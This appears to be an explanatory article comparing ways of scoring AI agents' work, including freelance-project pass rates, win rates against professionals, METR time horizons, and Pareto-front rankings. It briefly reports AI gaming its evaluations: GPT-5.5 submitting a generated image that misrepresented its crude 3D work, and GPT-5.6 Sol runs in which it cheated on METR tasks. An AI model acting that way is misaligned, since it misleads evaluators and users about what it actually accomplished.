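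| h-index | Yes, through self-citation | No | Often not |
| Separate measures | Yes, the most prolific system always stays in contention | Yes, if one measure counts bad outputs | There are no weights, but the choice of measures matters |

### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, counts the freelance projects that an AI agent completes to a professional standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The freelancers had spent 28.9 hours on each project on average. An agent receives the brief and the files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The project passes if most of them think that the agent's work is at least as good and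 that a reasonable client would accept it. Then

automation rate = projects passed/projects in the test

Every agent attempts the same projects, so the number passed and the share passed always give the same ranking.

The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects at launch in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) lists the top five on 10 November 2026. The last column converts the rates into numbers of projects.

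| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (listed as "Gemini Argon 4") | 17.1% | 41 |

Fable 5.2's lead on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard is far too large to be due to chance. The order of the other four is uncertain, since second place is only one project ahead of third and ten ahead of fifth. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals for the rates.

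The benchmark has two other scores that weigh the same work differently. Dollars earned adds up the freelancers' prices for the projects that pass. The Elo rating comes from comparisons between two agents' work, in which evaluators choose the one closer to being acceptable, so a near miss earns some credit. These were the results at the launch:

| Agent | Projects passed | Dollars earned | Elo rating |
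|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | 411 |

Kendall's tau is 0.8 between the rankings by projects and dollars, 0.67 between projects and Elo, and 0.47 between dollars and Elo. ChatGPT agent is fifth by projects but third by Elo. The reversal is small, because its 13-point Elo lead over Sonnet 4.5 corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons. The dollar ranking is also fragile, because some projects were worth more than $10,000 and a single one could have put any agent first.

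The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of reliability when almost all the work fails, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of it would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every success, which better protects against counting work that passed by chance.

### The price of failed attempts

An automation rate doesn't subtract anything for the harm failures do. Under the value formula with free checking, an agent that passes 2.5% of projects is worth using only if a failure does less than 2.6% as much harm as a success does good. For an agent that passes 41.3%, the limit is 70%. All agents attempt the same number of projects, so the harm per failure, c, doesn't change their order, but it determines whether even the best one is worth using.

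Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the total price of the projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human price, cheapest successful AI price)/Σ human price

Each sum runs over all projects. If every agent fails at a project, the formula uses the human price and leaves out what the failed attempts cost. A client would have to know in advance which projects an agent could do. Without that knowledge, a client who tries an agent first saves on average

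qH − a − r

where q is the agent's success rate, H is the freelancer's price, a is the price of the attempt and r is the cost of checking it. For a $200 job, the median in the benchmark, Fable 5's 15.8% success rate gives qH = $31.60. The test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it used the whole budget and succeeded equally often at every price, trying it first would lose money on any job below about $950, even with free checking.

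The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that this budget was three times the $50 allowed for other models because Fable 5 costs more per token. The limit for earlier agents was $30. The newer agents also had a second agent to criticise each draft before submission. Part of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from more work on each project, and the automation rate doesn't account for the cost of that work.

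The pass rate also depends on who applies the standard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human decisions on older models. On newer models it was much too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture that came from an image generator, not from its crude 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. But the AI judge put the models in nearly the right order (a Spearman correlation of 0.90), so it's more useful for ranking agents than for deciding whether to hire one.

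Partial credit can show progress below a high standard, where weak systems might otherwise all score zero. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on a marking scheme. When Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. However, partial credit assumes that a report with two thirds of the marks is worth two thirds as much as a finished one, when it may be worth nothing if somebody has to start again.

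### Winning against a professional

OpenAI's GDPval measures how often graders prefer a model's work to a professional's, and considers speed and cost separately. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *GDPval*. Its tasks cover 44 occupations and come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The score is

win rate = (wins + s × ties)/comparisons

where s is the credit for a tie, usually 1, 0.5 or 0. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in 100 comparisons model X wins 40 and ties 10, while model Y wins 30 and ties 25. Y leads by 55% to 50% if a tie counts as a success, and X leads by 40% to 30% if it doesn't. A buyer who only needs work as good as a professional's should count ties.

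Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, the leading model when GDPval launched, won 47% of comparisons. At about the same time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index passed 2.5% of projects. Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals, so most of this gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. GDPval's tasks are more self-contained and have detailed instructions, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often require many connected files. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even the freelance projects are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job.

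Later results often use Elo ratings instead of a win rate against people. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 in mid-2026 on a version called GDPval-AA v2, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. An Elo rating doesn't show whether either model's work is good enough to use.

Reporting speed and cost beside the win rate avoids choosing an exchange rate, but the two still interact. Patwardhan and colleagues consider models working under human oversight, where somebody has to check the result and may have to redo it. If the model takes time M, checking takes R, an expert takes H, and the work is usable with probability w, then

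expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours and the model six minutes, and checking the model's work takes one hour. The model is 70 times as fast as the expert. But if its work is usable 47% of the time and the expert does the task otherwise, the expected time is 4.8 hours, a saving of about 31%. If its work is usable 10% of the time, the expected time is 7.4 hours, and the expert would be faster without the model.

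### The size of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon replaces the number of outputs with the size of the task. METR gives models tasks that take people anything from seconds to many hours, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = logistic[β(log₂ h − log₂ t)]

Here t is the time a person needs, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds four times in five. Since logistic(1.39) is 0.8,

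80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

A model whose success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer has an 80% horizon far below its 50% horizon. If model X has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.5, its 80% horizon is about 1.5 hours. If model Y has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, its 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours. X therefore ranks above Y at 50% but below it at 80%. The 50% horizon is more useful to someone who can easily retry a failed task, and the 80% horizon is more useful to someone who can't.

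The definition of success can matter even more. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which it cheated count as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so Sol ranks slightly below it under the first rule and far above it under the second.

METR warned that none of the figures for Sol is robust. The longest task in the METR data that Tadepalli used took people 18.5 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond the tests. The gap between 11.3 and 12 hours is too small to say with any confidence that Opus 4.6 is ahead. For someone who wants the work done, counting cheating as failure is the better rule. But that rule gives the same score to a model that cheats and one that honestly reports that it is stuck, although cheating is more likely to mislead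 a user.

The curve also assumes that work that takes people longer is harder for AI. This fits coding reasonably well, but the Center for AI Safety found that it doesn't hold for freelance projects. Agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so a time horizon has little meaning for such a mixture of work. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

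### The best output in each category

Quality-diversity search is a family of methods for finding many different good solutions instead of one best solution. The searcher divides possible solutions into categories, for instance robots by height and weight, and keeps only the best one found in each. Justin Pugh and colleagues introduced the usual score for comparing such searches in 2015:

QD-score = Σ (quality of the best solution in each filled category)

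Researchers have used this score to compare ways of getting language models to write varied stories and poems, with another model judging the quality and category of each text. Paraphrases of one poem fall into the same category, and only the best of them counts, so adding paraphrases, a common way to inflate a count, does not inflate this score.

Volume also helps because each additional attempt may fill an empty category or improve on the best solution in a full one, and no attempt can lower the score. A system that writes a million bad poems and fifty good ones gets the same score as one that writes only the fifty. The score therefore suits a search in which nobody has to read the rejected outputs. If the judge makes random errors, however, more attempts also make it more likely that the "best" text in a category is one the judge overrated.

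The score also depends on where the quality scale starts. Suppose system A fills 50 categories with an average quality of 0.4, and system B fills 25 with an average of 0.9. B leads 22.5 to 20. If the judge's scale started 0.2 lower, every quality would be 0.2 higher, and A would lead 30 to 27.5. The differences in quality between the texts would be the same, but each filled category would add 0.2 more to the score, which helps A because it fills more categories. The zero point should mark work that is no better than nothing. The choice of categories also matters, because splitting each category in two favors a system that produces many slight variations.

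### The h-index

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to combine the number of a scientist's papers with their influence. It is the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each. A scientist whose papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4.

Uncited papers don't raise an author's h-index, so it is much harder to inflate than a publication count. It could be useful for judging prolific AI-assisted authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found one author with 456 ebooks and 37 ratings in total. If ratings replaced citations, that author's h-index would be at most 6, while an author with ten books and a hundred ratings for each would have an h-index of 10.

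Authors can still raise their own citation counts by writing more papers that cite their earlier ones. If someone writes 21 papers and each cites all the earlier ones, the h-index is 10 even if nobody else cites them. Language models make such a series quick to produce. Bad papers don't lower the index, and a citation that criticises a paper counts as much as one that builds on it.

The h-index rule that h papers need at least h citations each, rather than half or twice as many, is arbitrary. Suppose one scientist has 20 papers with 20 citations each, and another has 15 papers with 100 each. The first has the higher h-index, 20 to 15. If each of the h papers needed 1.5h citations, the second would lead 15 to 13.

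Ranking by h-index can also reverse when two scientists add identical achievements. A scientist with four papers cited four times each has an h-index of 4, and one with three papers cited six times each has an h-index of 3. If both then publish three more papers that get six citations each, the first scientist stays at 4 and the second rises to 6. The value formula can't produce this reversal, because it adds the same amount to both totals.

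### Consultants who became faster but not better

Combined scores can also hide which part has changed. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results out of 7. A task paid $15 for a grade of at least 2 and another $15 for a grade of at least 5. Participants' productivity was therefore

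earnings per minute = ($15 × [grade ≥ 2] + $15 × [grade ≥ 5])/minutes taken

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Access to any of the models raised average earnings from $0.73 to $1.79 per minute. Merali attributes about 53% of the gain to speed and 47% to better grades.

Each additional year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by about 8%. But on analytical and writing tasks, the average grade of people working with AI stayed near 4.3 whichever model they used, compared with about 3.5 for people without AI. The models' answers without human help improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. Participants thus improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse.

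They lost money by doing so, since a grade of 6 would have earned the bonus. Merali concludes that users limit the quality they get from a strong model. Participants may also have given the models less complete instructions than the researchers did. Either way, ranking models by their unaided answers would poorly predict the quality of work these users would submit.

The contrast between time and quality is uncertain because Merali measured the 8% time saving against the models' release dates but the flat grades against training compute. Measured against compute, the time saving isn't statistically significant either (p is about 0.31). The participants also used a plain chatbot with little access to tools, so the results may not apply to current agents.

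Total earnings per minute rose by about 3.7 cents for each month of model progress. That figure alone doesn't show whether the work got faster or better, and Merali attributes the rise mainly to speed. The score can also rank a quick, poor report above a slow, good one. A barely acceptable report that takes 7 minutes earns $2.14 per minute, while a perfect one that takes 20 minutes earns $1.50. If the bonus were $30 instead of $15, the perfect report would earn $2.25 per minute and rank first.

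### Ranking only when the measures agree

A researcher can avoid weights by publishing each measure separately and ranking one system above another only if it dominates the other. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto front, and a buyer can choose among them.

At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, Manus led on projects completed, dollars earned and Elo, so it was the only agent on the Pareto front and would rank first under any choice of weights. Grok 4 dominated ChatGPT agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dominated GPT-5, and every other agent dominated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 15 pairs, 11 have a definite order. The order of the other four, such as Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5, depends on how much a near miss is worth compared with a dollar earned.

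This result is called a partial order. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) use partial orders in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* to compare 354 combinations of language models and methods for choosing each next token. They scored the texts on coherence with the prompt, diversity of wording, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. For each of 1,314 prompts from Wikipedia articles, one combination beat another only if it scored better on at least one measure and worse on none.

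They then summarised the results in three ways. The first, a Bradley–Terry model extended to allow for ties, ranked a version of Mistral 7B first. The second, Q*Text, combines the actual values of the three measures, and ranked a version of Falcon 2 first. The third, union-free generic depth, keeps the partial orders and finds which are most typical across the prompts. With this method, the top five combinations in the Bradley–Terry ranking turned out to be incomparable, so they were ordered only because that model has to produce a complete ranking. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which version of Mistral came first. In 2025, some of the same researchers proposed a statistical test of whether one method's advantage holds under every reasonable way of weighing the measures.

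Garces Arias and colleagues consider the Pareto front itself hardly informative for large comparisons, because too many systems remain on it. If 354 systems had unrelated scores, about 6 would be on the front with two measures and about 22 with three. Even more would be on it if the measures conflicted. Adding a measure can also stop one system from dominating another. Claude Opus 5 was better than Fable 5 on GDPval-AA and cheaper to run on a separate set of tests, but it was worse at recalling facts, so it no longer dominates Fable 5 when recall is added as a third measure.

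Raw count is a particularly bad measure here. The system with the highest count always stays on the Pareto front, even if all its outputs are worthless, because no other system beats it on quantity. And when quality is below the break-even level, a system that beats another on both count and acceptance rate can still have lower value.

Both problems are smaller if the two measures are the numbers of good and bad outputs. A system with more good outputs and fewer bad ones is worth more, however much harm a bad output does, provided that good outputs are equally valuable and checking takes no time or money. A system that produces only bad outputs can't be on the Pareto front, because a system that produces nothing dominates it. In the AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5 had more right answers than Claude 4.1 Opus but also more wrong ones, so neither dominates the other.
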